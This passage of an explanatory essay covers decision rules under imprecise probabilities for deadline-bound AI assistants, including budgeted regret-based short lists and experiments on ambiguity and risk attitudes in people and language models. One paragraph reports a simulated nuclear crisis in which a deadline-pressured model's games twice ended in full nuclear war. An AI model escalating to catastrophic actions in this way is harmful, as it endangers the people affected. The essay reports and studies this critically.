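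Rules that compare options in pairs are easier to apply before a deadline, because the assistant needs to approximate only the corners of the set of priors. In the drive example, maximality needs only the priors 0.3 and 0.7, whereas E-admissibility also needs the priors between them. This seems a good reason to prefer maximality when time is short. Troffaes proved his bounds for unknown facts and a single utility function, so they apply to unknown values only if the specifications share a unit.

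### Short lists for a hurried person

Maximality can leave more options than an owner has time to read. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) propose rules that return at most $k$ options, a limit the user sets in advance. They describe choosing the list as a contest against an adversary who can use any option left off it.

Both versions select the list that minimizes the loss, which is the largest difference, over the credal set, between the expected value of an omitted option and that of a listed one. In the *minimax* version, we choose an option from the list first, and the adversary then chooses the omitted option that maximizes the loss. In the *maximin* version, the adversary chooses an omitted option first, and we then choose the listed option that minimizes the loss.

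In the shared drive example, both versions return Archive if $k$ is 1, because its largest loss is 2.5, compared with 4 for Delete and Keep. If $k$ is 2, both return Delete and Keep, because Archive, the only option left out, could beat either by at most 1.5. The best single option is therefore not on the best list of two. This makes sense if an owner will choose from the list, because Delete and Keep give either kind of owner an option worth 10. It also means that an assistant can't build the best list by starting with the best option and adding others one at a time.

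Nakharutai and colleagues tested the rules on 500 randomly generated problems, each with 20 options, five states and 20 priors. Six of the options in each problem were maximal. They also tested a greedy method that adds one option at a time.

| Method | Lists of 2 with only maximal options | Lists of 6 with only maximal options |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 100% | 44% |
| Maximin | 99.2% | 100% |
| Greedy | 94.8% | 15.8% |

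On average, 88.4% of the options in the minimax lists of six were still maximal. A negative loss guarantees that a list contains every maximal option. In 100 further problems with ten maximal options each, maximin lists of ten always had a negative loss, but minimax lists of ten had one only 28% of the time. Minimax lists of 13 had one 97% of the time.

The drawback of maximin is that it can be slow. The minimax list takes polynomial time to find, while the central step in finding the maximin list is NP-complete. Nakharutai and colleagues recommend maximin when it is feasible to compute and minimax otherwise. Short lists are manageable, since there are only 190 ways to choose two options from 20. But there are over a billion ways to choose six from 100, so an assistant with a close deadline might have to accept the less reliable minimax list.

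They also show that the minimax and maximin versions can suit different purposes. In one example, a system has to predict three yes-or-no labels and has only an interval for the probability of each. All eight predictions are maximal, so maximality rules none of them out. For a set of two predictions, the minimax rule returns a pair that disagree on every label, and the maximin rule returns a pair that differ only on the most uncertain one. If the labels were facts about what an owner wants, the maximin pair would amount to one question about that label, which a hurried owner could answer quickly. The minimax pair would be harder to use, because the owner might agree with part of each prediction.

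These experiments concerned unknown facts and involved no people, so they don't show that shorter lists help people decide faster or better. The lists also depend on the size of possible losses, so for unknown values they have the same problem with units as minimax regret.

### People and language models

Economists have run many experiments on how people choose when probabilities are unknown, but most don't involve a deadline. For example, *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) provides people's stakes and choices in tasks based on Ellsberg's urns, for studying attitudes to ambiguity and how stable they are. In 2018, Aurélien Baillon and co-authors tested time pressure and reported that it made people less sensitive to differences in likelihood but not more averse to ambiguity. If this also applies to owners, a hurried owner may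 respond less to the evidence and won't necessarily become more cautious.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on a similar choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and another with 50 balls in an unknown ratio. Most models almost always chose the known urn, far more consistently than people typically do. The models tested included small open ones such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, so the result may not apply to the most capable systems. Steering towards sadness made two of the models less averse to the unknown urn, which suggests that the preference doesn't come from a fixed decision rule.

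Choosing the known urn also can't show that a model uses a credal set. If both urns pay the same, a precise Bayesian who thinks red and black are equally likely is indifferent between them and may always choose the known urn. A better test would reduce the payment on the known urn until the model switched, or use Ellsberg's two pairs of bets, where no single prior fits the usual choices.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) used more realistic tasks, in which models steered a drone through uncertain wind, assigned urgency levels to patients and managed investments. They received information in stages, assessed the risk and then decided, so the researchers could separate what a model believed from how cautiously it acted. Hale (2026), in *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations*, reports on what appears to be the same research. Models that took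 more risks in one task tended to do so in the others, training on human feedback changed their attitudes, and human experts often misjudged how much risk a model was taking. This matters for deadlines because a developer who lets a model act alone when time runs out needs to know how cautious it is.

Transcend's *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which two models played the leaders of opposing countries. In each round, the models sent messages and issued military orders, and a human referee updated the scenario. According to Transcend, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game when it had unlimited time to negotiate. When the researchers imposed a deadline, it won most of its games, and two of them ended in full strategic nuclear war.

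This is a press account of one older model, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a model that is cautious without a deadline will stay cautious with one. The game also differed from the cases discussed here. Its deadline changed the strategic situation, since a player who is behind has to act before the game ends, and the model had no owner to consult about what to value.

None of these experiments tests an agent that has a credal set over unknown values and must act before a deadline. A simple test of one would be easy to build from the shared drive. Simulated owners would differ in what they want and how quickly they reply, and each assistant would have the same computing time and the same limited evidence about them. Researchers could vary the reply times and the deadline, and measure how much each rule loses with each kind of owner. They would need to include some populations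 of owners for which the single prior is accurate and others for which it is badly wrong, so that the test doesn't favour either approach.
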